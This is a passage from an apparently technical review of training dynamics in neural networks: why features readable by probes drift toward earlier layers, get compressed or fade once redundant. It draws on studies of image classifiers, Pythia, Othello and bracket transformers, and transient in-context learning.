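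To test whether a feature from one layer and epoch (for example, layer 8 at epoch 100) also exists at another (layer 5 at epoch 40), they compared profiles in two ways. First, they applied the original autoencoder unchanged, like a frozen probe, to the activations of layer 5 at epoch 40. Then they searched the autoencoder trained at that layer and epoch for the entry with the most similar profile, which can find a feature even if its direction has changed. They measured similarity in both cases by rank correlation, which is high when the same images activate both features most strongly, and kept the larger of the two correlations.

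Repeating this for every layer and epoch gives a grid of similarities S(ℓ, t) for the feature. The researchers discard any cell below half of the highest value, not counting the original cell, and then calculate the feature's centre at each epoch:

m(t) = Σ ℓ · exp(S(ℓ, t)) / Σ exp(S(ℓ, t)).

A feature's drift is its centre late in its active life minus its centre early on, so a negative drift means the feature moved towards the input. A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread across many layers.

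Features moved towards the input much more often than towards the output. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point in the grid. Movement towards the input was most common in the first part of training, and the average drift was about 2.5 layers in the regions where it was strongest. Features identified at epoch 1 mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. Features in deep layers settled first, while those in shallow layers remained less stable throughout.

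The centre is another weighted average of layer numbers, so it shares the weakness of the expected layer. Similarities run from 0 to 1, and the exponential turns them into weights between 1 and 2.7, so the centre depends mainly on which layers pass the threshold. If a feature passes equally in layers 5 to 8 and later only in layers 5 and 6, its centre falls from 6.5 to 5.5 without any layer gaining it. Excluding widely spread features from the migrating group limits this effect. The matching can also fail because an autoencoder can miss a feature that is present. The researchers used only one random seed per dataset and list tests with more seeds and architectures as future work.

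### Important features become easier to compute

A study of another image classifier used a measure that can distinguish a gain in lower layers from a loss in the last one. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They extracted 10,000 features from its penultimate layer and tested how well a linear probe could decode each feature from the earlier layers. The complexity of a feature z is

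K(z) = 1 − (1/n) Σ I(ℓ),

where I(ℓ) is the usable information about z in layer ℓ and n is the number of layers. A feature that a probe can already read in the first layers, such as a patch of sky blue, has low complexity. One that becomes readable only at the end, such as an insect's legs, has high complexity.

If we treat the accuracies in the four-layer example as usable information, we can see how K differs from the expected layer. K starts at 0.25, falls to 0.175 if the lower layers improve, and rises to 0.35 if only the last layer gets worse. K therefore falls only if some layer improves, and migration towards the input also requires such an improvement if it is more than a loss at the top.

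Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. The features' average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off. But for the 1% of features that contributed most to the network's class scores, complexity fell during training. The researchers compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling in the layers near the input, where later layers can build on them.

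This result could also mean that the network came to rely more on features that were already simple, without any feature moving to an earlier layer. The researchers extracted the features separately at each epoch, so the top 1% at epoch 10 need not be the top 1% at epoch 90. Important features were about equally likely to be simple or complex at the end of the first epoch, and were mostly simple by the end of training. Following the same features from epoch to epoch, as Järve and colleagues do, would distinguish the two explanations. Fel and colleagues also point out that K is based on the assumption that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which is clearly false early in training.

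### Why the best layer might move

These studies suggest that the best layer for a feature moves towards the input in three steps. First, the lower layers learn to compute a feature that the upper layers used to compute. Then skip connections, the additions that form the residual stream in a transformer, carry the feature upward. Finally, the last layers specialise in producing the output, which makes the feature harder to read there.

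The steps depend on each other. Suppose a four-layer network starts with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, from the first layer to the last. If the lower layers improve and the skip connections preserve the improvement, the accuracies might become 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The feature is available earlier, but the last layer is still as good as any other. The best layer clearly moves down only when the last layer's accuracy drops, for example to 0.7.

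Evidence for the first step is observational. XLM-R's lower layers improved late in training, and features in the vision transformer drifted towards the input, but neither study changed the network to find out why. A plausible reason is that more layers can use a feature if it is computed early. *Tapered Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect support. It improved language models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters by making the feed-forward networks larger in earlier layers and smaller in later ones. Extra capacity evidently helped more near the input than near the output, but the result doesn't show where any given feature is easiest to read.

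Fel and colleagues measured the second step directly. At each block of the ResNet50, they compared each feature's final values with the activations that the skip connection carried and with those that the block added. For the 100 simplest features, the skip connection carried nearly all the information from about the third block onwards. For the 100 most complex features, both paths built up the information gradually. In the vision transformer, features identified in the first layer spread over more layers as training continued, and Järve and colleagues suggest that skip connections may be the reason. Both findings are correlational, and neither study removed the skip connections.

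For the third step, *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) describes how trained language models divide up their layers. It translated each layer's activations directly into words, using the same map that produces the model's output. In Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 to 6 mostly matched the current input word, while layers 21 to 26 mostly matched the next word, which the model has to predict. The switch happened around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B followed a similar pattern but switched at different depths. Late layers that hold the next word in this form may have less room for other information, but these models had already finished training, so the results don't show when the division developed.

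Hackett and colleagues came closest to testing this step directly when they deleted late feed-forward outputs in the robot model. Their result explains part of a late-layer drop but doesn't show how the best layer moved during training.

### The tunnel effect

Researchers have tested the role of late layers more thoroughly in image classifiers. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that large classifiers divide into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, transform the images until a linear probe can tell the classes apart. In the remaining layers, called the tunnel, probe accuracy barely improves, and the activations come to span only about as many independent directions as there are classes. In VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 image dataset, a probe at the seventh layer reached at least 98% of the network's final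 accuracy.

Probes for the classes in the training task don't lose accuracy in the tunnel. But probes for classes the network was never trained to recognise were usually most accurate just before the tunnel and less accurate inside it. A world-state feature that isn't part of the output is like these classes, because training doesn't directly require the last layers to keep it separable.

Masarczyk and colleagues also showed this loss by training a VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others. Accuracy on the first five fell from about 92% to 51%. Retraining only the final classifier on top of the tunnel raised it to 56%, while attaching a new classifier to the end of the extractor raised it to 74%. So more information about the old classes was readable before the tunnel than after it.

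They also changed the networks to find out what controls the tunnel:

- In plain feed-forward networks, adding layers made the tunnel longer but did not change where it started, which was always the fourth layer.
- Training on fewer classes generally made the tunnel longer.
- Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values made the network much less accurate, so these layers matter to the output even though they add almost nothing for a probe.
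- Removing the skip connections from two ResNets made the tunnel slightly stronger. Probe accuracy levelled off two layers earlier than with skip connections, and accuracy on unfamiliar classes fell further.

Only the last experiment in these studies intervened on skip connections, and it shows that a tunnel can form without them. Losses were stronger without skip connections, which fits the idea that they help later layers keep features from earlier ones. But the researchers did not track a feature's best layer through training in these altered networks.

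The main problem with using the tunnel to explain migration is timing. In VGG-19, the activations of the deeper layers collapsed to a few directions within the first 75 training steps and stayed that way. By contrast, XLM-R's final layer learned grammar early, then lost some of it over hundreds of thousands of updates. A tunnel that forms almost immediately can explain why the last layers are a poor place to read a feature, but not why they get worse later.

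The tunnel is also not universal. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks with different images, numbers of classes and architectures, and fitted 8,604 probes. They measured a tunnel's strength by the share of the best layer's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets that remained at the penultimate layer. They found strong tunnels in 39 networks, medium in 13, weak in 8 and negligible in 4. Training on randomly cropped and flipped images raised the remaining share from 64% to 78%. More classes and higher-resolution images also weakened the tunnel, while the ratio of parameters to training images, which Masarczyk and colleagues had emphasised, mattered less. Among widely used networks already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50, the architecture in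 which Fel and colleagues found sedimentation.

If the number of possible outputs has a similar effect in sequence models, a network that chooses among 60 Othello squares should lose more of its features in the last layers than a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. The Othello results so far don't support this, since mine-or-yours probes stay above 99% accurate through the last layer. An Othello network needs the whole board to work out which moves are legal, whereas an image classifier can ignore everything about a picture except its class, so how much of a feature survives in the last layers may depend more on whether the output still requires it than on the number of outputs.

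## Compression: when a feature is shrunk, packed or discarded

The collapse of activations in an image classifier's tunnel is one kind of compression, but researchers use the word for several changes that affect probes differently. A feature shrinks when its values shift the activations by less than before. The network packs a feature when it represents the feature in fewer directions or in directions shared with other features. It discards a feature when the activations no longer determine the feature's value, so no kind of probe could recover it.

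### Shrinking

Suppose that an activation z carries a feature c, which has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, at amplitude a:

z = a c + e,

where e is a disturbance unrelated to c, with standard deviation ν. The best linear probe then scores

r² = a² / (a² + ν²).

If ν is 0.3 and a falls from 1 to 0.3, r² falls from 0.92 to 0.50. Some information is lost in this case. If c and e are normally distributed, z holds ½ log₂(1 + a²/ν²) bits about c, which drops from 1.8 bits to 0.5.

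Most trained networks compute their activations without any randomness, so e stands for other features that affect the same activations in a way the probe can't subtract, rather than for random noise. The score depends only on the ratio of a to ν, so r² would also drop from 0.92 to 0.50 if the feature kept its amplitude of 1 and the disturbance grew from 0.3 to 1. Something like this probably happened in the robot model, where Hackett and colleagues could read depth better after they deleted the late feed-forward outputs. The score doesn't change if every activation in the layer shrinks by the same factor.

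It does change for a probe with a penalty on its weights, such as the ones McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero. A small activation needs a large weight, and the penalty makes large weights expensive. For a feature with no disturbance at all, z = a c, the probe's weight w minimises

(1 − w a)² + λ|w|.

The minimum lies at w a = 1 − λ/(2a), which gives

r² = 1 − (λ/2a)²

as long as a is greater than λ/2. At smaller amplitudes the best weight is zero, and so is r².

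| Amplitude a | r² with disturbance 0.3, no penalty | r² with no disturbance, λ = 0.01 | r² with no disturbance, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |

In the λ = 0.01 column, the score falls from almost perfect to zero even though z still determines c exactly. Choosing λ on validation data, as McGrath and colleagues did, guards against this if the candidate values include small enough ones. With λ = 0.001, an amplitude of 0.01 would give an r² of 0.9975.

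The same formula applies to a feature that keeps its overall size but spreads evenly over k activations. Each activation then has amplitude a/√k, and the penalised probe's score is the same as if the whole feature had shrunk to that amplitude. Spreading a feature of amplitude 1 over all 16,384 activations of an AlphaZero block would lower r² from almost 1 to 0.59 at λ = 0.01.

### Packing

Suppose that two unrelated features, c₁ and c₂, each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and the network stores both in a single activation:

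z = c₁ + ½ c₂.

The four combinations give z the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A probe that can apply a separate rule to each value reads both features perfectly. A linear probe has an r² of 0.8 for c₁ and 0.2 for c₂. A probe that compares z with a single threshold always gets c₁ right but gets c₂ right only 75% of the time.

The two r² values add up to 1 because z is one number. For any set of uncorrelated features, the r² values of the best linear probes can't add up to more than the number of independent directions in the activations. A tunnel with ten directions could hold ten features that linear probes read perfectly, or a hundred with an average r² of at most 0.1. This helps explain why linear probes read features outside the training task less well there.

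The limit is much looser in the Othello network. Two directions are enough to represent whether a square is empty, mine or yours, so the whole board needs at most 128 of the 512 available directions. The network could still pack the board if other information filled the rest, but the board alone doesn't require this.

### What different probes would show

These calculations predict how the score should change during training for three kinds of refit probe.

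| Change in the feature | Linear probe with a fixed penalty | Linear probe without a penalty | Nonlinear probe without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks, with no disturbance | Falls, eventually to 0 | Holds | Holds |
| Shrinks, with a constant disturbance | Falls | Falls | Falls, unless the probe can work out the disturbance |
| Shares directions with other features | Falls | Falls | Holds if each combination of values stays distinct |
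| Disappears from the activations | Falls to the floor | Falls to the floor | Falls to the floor |

A probe without a penalty needs many more examples than it has weights. A nonlinear probe can succeed even when the network no longer represents the feature. For example, AlphaZero's activations in a late block may still determine where the pieces are, and a large enough probe could calculate the material count from those positions. Its success would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the network still represents material as a quantity.

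### The dispute over a late compression phase

The idea that networks discard information late in training comes from information bottleneck theory. Let X be a network's input, Y its target and Z its activations. The best representation, according to the theory, minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z),

where β sets how much predicting the target matters compared with forgetting the input. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training has two phases. In the first, the activations gain information about the target. In the second, they lose information about the input that doesn't help to predict it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in feed-forward networks in 2017.

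Saxe, Bansal and colleagues replied in 2018 that the compression phase depended on the networks' activation function, the nonlinear step applied to each unit's output. Goldfeld and colleagues then found that networks can generalise without compressing.

Much of the trouble comes from how researchers estimated the information, because their method counts a change of scale or shape as a loss. Activations vary continuously, so they sorted the values into bins and counted how often each bin occurred. With bins 0.1 wide, a feature that shrinks from an amplitude of 1 to 0.01 ends up in one or two bins, and the estimated information drops sharply even though every value is still distinct. An activation function that flattens out at −1 and 1 has a similar effect, because many outputs fall into the bins at the two ends as the weights grow.

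Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, studied the same question in language models. To estimate how much the activations reveal about the current token and the next one, they scaled every activation vector to the same length, compared it with a set of random directions and computed the entropy of the resulting pattern of similarities, averaged over all layers. In OLMo2 7B, a model with public checkpoints, information about the next token rose first. Then, roughly as the prediction loss levelled off, information about the current token began to fall, as the theory predicts. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved the same way, but the 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase and then fluctuated and drifted away from the theoretical optimum.

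Across 47 finished models, the ratio of information about the next token to information about the current one correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52. Large language models therefore seem to go through a late compression phase, although it isn't universal. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also cautions that models aren't guaranteed to converge to an optimal bottleneck and that their late layers still contain very rich information.

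It's harder to draw conclusions about world-state features. Conklin and colleagues measured information about tokens or short strings of tokens, not about the situation behind the text, and they averaged across all layers. Their method also ignores the length of each vector, so it wouldn't detect a layer that shrinks as a whole. The theory also predicts that a network will keep whatever it needs for its output, which in Othello includes the board. Intermediate quantities, perhaps including AlphaZero's imbalance score, are better candidates for late compression.

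### Entropy in Pythia's middle layers

Another measure of compression asks how many directions the activations use. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, applied it to the token vectors of a single prompt. Let pᵢ be the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along their i-th principal direction. The matrix-based entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The entropy of a layer's vectors is 0 if they all lie along one line, and log r if they spread evenly over r directions. Skean and colleagues computed it for every layer of Pythia-410M at checkpoints from step 1 to step 143,000. Entropy fell steadily in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after the start of training.

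Although this looks like packing on its own, the middle layers were also the most useful ones. In finished models of several types, some middle layer beat the final layer by an average of 2% to 16% on 32 tasks that use a model's activations to classify, cluster or rank texts. In an earlier version of the work, *Does Representation Matter?*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024) also concluded from a contrastive measure that the middle layers' representations became more distinct as their entropy fell.

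Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a simpler cause for the drop in entropy. In the middle layers of many language models, the first token's vector grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual length. They proved that such a vector must lower the entropy, because the largest share p₁ is at least M/(M + R), where M is the vector's squared length and R is the total squared length of all the other vectors.

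For example, if the first vector in a 101-token prompt is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, M is 10,000 times R. Then p₁ is at least 0.9999, and by their upper bound the entropy S is at most about 0.0015, compared with a maximum of 4.6 for 101 vectors. S would be this close to zero even if the other hundred vectors pointed in completely different directions.

Their experiments support this explanation. When they deleted the first feed-forward network's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, normalised entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, the giant vector, the low entropy and the attention from other tokens to the first token all appeared together around training step 1,000 and persisted. Linear probes for question answering also performed best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where entropy was low.

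Entropy computed this way therefore doesn't show whether the network has compressed a feature that a probe reads from a later token. Skean and colleagues' curves kept falling long after step 1,000, so something besides the first appearance of the giant vector may have contributed. Recomputing the entropy at each checkpoint without the first token would show how much of the fall remains.

### Concept energy

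Measuring a single feature would be more useful than measuring the whole layer. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) introduced such a measure, called concept energy, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. It measures how strongly the model's prediction loss depends on the directions from which a linear probe reads a concept.

The calculation starts with a probe, which supplies k directions in a space of d dimensions. Write U for these directions. For each token, the gradient g is a vector showing how the loss would change if the activations changed slightly. The share of the gradient that falls within the probe's directions is

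π = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²,

with both sums running over a sample of tokens. A random set of k directions would capture a share of k/d on average, so Wang and colleagues take

OE = log₂( π / (k/d) ).

They then repeat this for a control probe, trained to predict labels assigned to words at random. Concept energy is the real probe's OE minus the control's. For example, if each probe has 10 directions out of 1,000, a random set of 10 would capture 1% of the gradient. If the real probe captures 8% and the control 2%, their OE values are 3 and 1, and the concept energy is 2. The loss is then four times as sensitive to the real concept's directions as to the control's.

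Wang and colleagues followed 12 concepts, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, types of name and word frequency, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. Decodability, measured as the real probe's score minus the control's, usually rose throughout training or levelled off, but energy often didn't. In Pythia-1B, energy peaked for six of the seven concepts with discrete labels, mostly between steps 64 and 1,000, then declined but stayed above zero. So energy can fall without a drop in decodability. For most of the word-frequency measures, energy fluctuated and tended to rise late in training.

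The energy measure uses the gradient of the loss, not the size of the activations, so a fall in energy doesn't necessarily mean the feature has shrunk. A feature can keep its full amplitude while the loss becomes less sensitive to it. Wang and colleagues also warn that energy doesn't show whether the model relies on the concept. The measure is useful here mainly because it shows that a concept can stay decodable after the loss has become less focused on it.

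Word frequency is a similar case. The models' predictions came closest to simple word frequencies at step 256 in Pythia-410M and step 128 in Pythia-1B, then moved away from them. A probe could still read a word's frequency from the activations long afterwards.

Energy might still be an early sign of learning. Its first clear peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B. But if we use the point by which half of the total energy has accumulated instead of the first peak, energy comes first for only four concepts in each model. About 45% of the curves for individual layers also had more than one peak.

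### Sparser codes after learning

In 2024 Ratzon and colleagues described a more direct example of compression that continues after a network has learned its task. Many units in a network trained on a simplified navigation task came to respond to particular places. Performance levelled off quickly, but further training made the activity sparser, which took far longer than learning the task. Position is a world-state feature, so this example is closer to a game board than the grammar example is.

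A sparser code doesn't necessarily lower a probe's score. If the same information moves from many units into a few, each with a larger amplitude, a penalised probe will score higher, according to the calculation for spread-out features. The probe would score lower if the network silenced units it needed to separate one place from another. So although sparsification late in training shows that a representation can keep changing after the loss has settled, it doesn't by itself predict fading.

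### Training that removes a feature

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) gives the clearest example of a feature being discarded. It studies pairs of networks that explain activations in words. One network describes an activation vector, the other rebuilds the vector from the description, and a close match between the original and rebuilt vectors counts as evidence that the description is accurate. Dingeto tested these pairs on small eight-layer transformers trained on 120,000 made-up stories. Each story filled slots in a template, such as a character's name, a place and an object, so the correct content was always known.

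One way to make the descriptions more accurate is to train the transformer as well, with an added term that pulls its activations towards their own reconstructions. At every strength Dingeto tried, this removed the slots' contents from the activations, while perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, stayed the same. Freshly trained probes failed too, so the cause wasn't an old probe that no longer fitted. (In a separate experiment, probes did go stale while the information survived.)

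The reconstruction is an incomplete copy, so pulling the activations towards it shrinks whatever the copy leaves out. In a simplified example where each training step shrinks the omitted part by 1%, less than 1% of it would be left after 500 steps. The shrinkage alone wouldn't stop a linear probe with no penalty from reading the information, but other activity in the same directions could easily hide what remained. Dingeto concludes that the information is gone. The probes were linear, so a nonlinear trace could still exist, but real loss is the most likely explanation because the added term directly rewards removing the information.

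The model could lose this content without predicting any worse, presumably because attention can still fetch it from earlier tokens. For example, the character's name appears again later in the story, but the probes read the vector at a single position, and the name is still available at the earlier tokens that contain it. The network can therefore discard a feature at the probed position without losing it altogether. The experiment shows that a network can lose a decodable feature without its predictions getting worse, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, which has no term that pulls activations towards a reconstruction.

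In another experiment, closer to ordinary training, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M further with small linear classifiers attached to its sixth layer. The classifiers were trained to identify which of 64 common words had appeared recently, and which of those words, if any, had appeared exactly eight tokens earlier. This training made both features easy to decode. Dingeto then removed the classifiers and continued training on text prediction alone, fitting new linear probes along the way. The control model never had the classifiers. The table's AUC figures (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) cover one of the two groups into which Dingeto divided the words.

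| Steps after removal | Recent words, AUC | Same, control | Word eight tokens back, accuracy | Same, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.768 | 0.991 | 0.115 |
| 250 | 0.827 | 0.769 | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 | 0.771 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 | 0.770 | 0.169 | 0.136 |

Most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, even when the later text came from the same source as the earlier text, so a change of data wasn't the cause. The penalty on the probes for recent words probably doesn't explain the fall either. Choosing it separately for each group of words, from values between 10 and 10,000, had given the same AUC to three decimal places. AUC also depends only on the order of the probe's outputs, which doesn't change if they all shrink by the same factor.

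All of these probes were linear, so the network could have packed the information into a nonlinear form instead of discarding it. The information stayed linearly decodable only while something in the training maintained it. When Dingeto applied the classifiers' loss at every tenth step instead of removing it, the AUC for recent words was still 0.849 after 2,000 steps, and accuracy on the word eight tokens back was 0.891.

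## Redundancy: when the output stops depending on the feature

In Dingeto's experiment, two features stayed readable only while part of the training loss rewarded them. In ordinary training, the prediction loss provides this reward, and it stops rewarding a feature that has become redundant. Losing the reward doesn't remove the feature by itself, so something else must also happen before a probe's score falls.

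### How a feature loses its support

Suppose that a network answers yes/no questions and that its score for "yes" is

q = u f + v g,

where f is the feature, g is a signal from another part of the network, and u and v are weights. The network gives "yes" the probability σ(q). With the usual loss, the gradient on u is

(σ(q) − y) f,

where y is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The term in brackets is the network's error. Early in training, suppose that only the feature contributes and that it raises the score to 3 on questions whose answer is yes. The error is then about 0.047 in size. If the other route later adds 4 to the score, the error shrinks to about 0.0009, and the gradient on u becomes about 50 times smaller. The same error multiplies the gradients of the earlier weights that compute f, so they lose their support too.

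A vanishing gradient leaves the weights where they are. Weight decay and interference from other learning can then erode the feature.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In the common "decoupled" version, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηκ, where η is the learning rate and κ is the strength of the decay. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and κ = 0.1, a step removes 0.003% of the weight. A weight with no gradient therefore halves in

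ln 2 / (3 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 23,100 steps,

and after 100,000 steps only 5% of it is left. If the feature reaches the probed layer through two such weights in a row, its amplitude halves in about 11,600 steps. This shrinkage lowers an unpenalised probe's score only if other activity hides the feature.

Decay at this rate doesn't fit two of the falls already described. It would remove less than 1% of a weight in 250 steps, but in that time Dingeto's network lost most of what it had gained. Decay also slows in proportion to the learning rate, but AlphaZero's material score began to decline at about the time the learning rate was cut tenfold.

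Interference could act faster. The network keeps adjusting the same weights for other purposes, and if a change damages a redundant feature, predictions don't get worse, so no gradient repairs the damage. Interference is a more plausible explanation of Dingeto's result, although Dingeto did not separate the two causes.

### Bracket depth with no weight decay

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied a feature that the network seems to barely use. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). The world-state feature is depth, the number of brackets still open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to know the type of the most recent bracket still open, which it can't get from depth.

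The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. One 64-dimensional network was trained on 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. Its prediction accuracy, its attention to the matching bracket, and the score of a linear probe for depth all levelled off by about step 5,000 and stayed stable until training ended at step 500,000. The probe was only moderately good, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth and an r² of 0.44.

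Sharma and colleagues tested what the networks use on four harder versions of the task, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. After 300,000 steps, these networks closed more than 99.8% of brackets correctly when the matching bracket was at least ten positions back, and r² for depth was between 0.71 and 0.89. Deleting the depth directions from the residual stream did not lower this accuracy. Blocking the single attention connection to the matching bracket lowered it by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random connection.

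Ablating the depth directions after the final layer can show that the readout doesn't need them, but not that earlier computation didn't use them, because attention has already fetched the matching bracket by then. An appendix reports a test that removed the probes' directions from the vectors that the second layer's attention compares to find a match. The share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The appendix reports no comparison with random directions for this test, so the fall may not be specific to the directions the probes found.

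Tracking depth can also help the networks predict the training data. A sequence can end only when no bracket is open, and at the maximum depth the next symbol must be a closing bracket. The accuracy measure covers only the type of the closing bracket, so it would not show whether the networks used depth for these predictions.

The networks trained without weight decay, so disuse alone need not make a feature fade, at least for a feature with a small role and within half a million steps. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ throughout, as in the calculation above, so a decay strength of 0.1 would have shrunk a weight with no gradient by a factor of about three million over the same run. Retraining the 64-dimensional network with that decay strength would show whether depth is unused, because the feature could survive only if it still received some gradient.

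### Why a network builds features that its next prediction doesn't need

A network trained only to predict the next symbol might be expected to ignore anything that doesn't affect that symbol. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it doesn't by dividing the training gradient into three parts. For the residual stream at a given layer and position in the sequence:

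- The direct part comes from the prediction made at that position.
- The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, which read this position through attention.
- The shared part comes through paths that bypass this vector. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so when it learns to compute a feature where the feature is useful, the feature also appears where it isn't.

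They tested this on a six-layer Othello network trained on about five million random games. At each move, they counted an occupied square as useful if flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. They trained the network once, fitted linear probes for the board, and then repeated the training run exactly. During the second run, they added up how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these sums. A positive sum means the corresponding part of the gradient helped build the feature.

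| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Other occupied squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct part had no measurable effect on features for squares that don't affect the next move, but the other two parts still built those features. Probes decoded these squares less accurately than the useful ones in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. The measurements cover 16 central squares and every fourth move in one training run, and the researchers describe the results for individual squares as noisy.

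Rofin and colleagues also trained an Othello network "myopically", an idea they took from earlier work on whether language models plan ahead. Myopic training stops the loss at one position from sending gradients to the activations at other positions. The network can still look back at earlier moves, but training never rewards it for storing information there for later use. The myopic network trained less stably and ended with worse predictions, and probes recovered the board state from its activations much less well. Some of that drop could be due to the network's poorer training overall.

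A simpler task, finding which symbol most often followed the symbol "A", gives cleaner evidence. It takes two layers of attention working together. Normal networks reached 0.99 accuracy and myopic ones 0.76. But myopic training doesn't always harm features this much. In small language models trained on children's stories, it raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as they did with normal training.

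A feature loses all its support only when all three parts of the gradient disappear. This may be why the Othello board stays readable in the last layers of finished networks. A square that has no effect on the next move can matter a few moves later, and the same weights have to represent it then. Bracket depth could persist for a similar reason: the network needs it at the extremes and computes it with the same weights everywhere.

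A feature can also look idle when a researcher checks only its effect on the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time at a single token in the language model Gemma 2 2B, then divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next one. Across about 14,600 features, this ratio ranged from 0.002 to more than 13,000. An important feature at the upper end would look useless if its ablation were scored on the next token alone.

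### In-context learning that gives way to memory

The best-studied case of one route replacing another involves a strategy rather than a world-state feature. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a task that could be solved either by using examples in the input (in-context learning) or by recalling answers stored during training (in-weights learning).

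Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from a matching image or remember it. To test copying, they relabelled the characters at random with 0 and 1. To test memory, they used sequences that contained no matching image.

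Accuracy on the copying test rose and then fell in training runs of up to 50 million steps, while memory slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues used the same set-up in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, so they could not have seen the decline.

Singh and colleagues found that copying faded more slowly as they raised the strength of L2 regularisation towards 0.0001. L2 regularisation adds the sum of the squared weights, times a chosen strength, to the loss. If copying had faded because weight decay wore away weights that the network no longer needed, a stronger penalty should have made it fade faster. At the best settings, copying lasted for the whole run, and memory was the strategy that appeared and then faded. Above 0.0001 copying became transient again, but the networks did not learn to rely on memory either, which suggests that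 the penalty was hampering learning in general.

The researchers conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memory. A short calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that a route runs through two weights in a row and adds w₁ w₂ k to the score of the right answer, where k measures how strong its input signal is. The smallest sum of squared weights that produces a score of s is

w₁² + w₂² = 2s / k.

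If two routes have k = 4 and k = 1, the second needs four times as large a penalty for the same score. Any split between them has a larger penalty than the first route alone, so weight decay moves the whole score to the first route, even if the network learned the second one first. Decay can therefore remove a world-state feature when its replacement needs a smaller penalty, and it may protect the feature when the replacement needs a larger one.

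L2 regularisation also differs from the decoupled decay in the halving calculation. Singh and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If a weight's only gradient comes from the penalty, Adam scales that gradient up to a full-sized step, however weak the penalty is. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.1 would lose more than half its size within a few hundred steps. The penalty thus shrinks weights with no other gradient much faster than decoupled decay does. Copying still persisted, so the weights behind it were probably still receiving gradients from the prediction loss.

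Two more experiments suggest that the strategies compete. Copying still faded when the researchers penalised only the attention weights, but it lasted better when they penalised only the image encoder or only the feed-forward layers, where earlier work suggests that networks store memorised facts. Copying also faded more slowly in networks with a wider residual stream. Extra width did not consistently help networks trained on data that only copying could solve, so it seems to help by reducing the conflict between the two strategies.

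### Strategies that compete and share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyze in detail, with two layers of attention and no feed-forward networks. Each sequence held two labelled images and a query image. The network's final strategy was a hybrid. It looked for the label it had learned to associate with the query image, but could find that label only if it appeared in the sequence. When the researchers swapped the two labels, the network followed the swap early in training but later gave the label it had learned.

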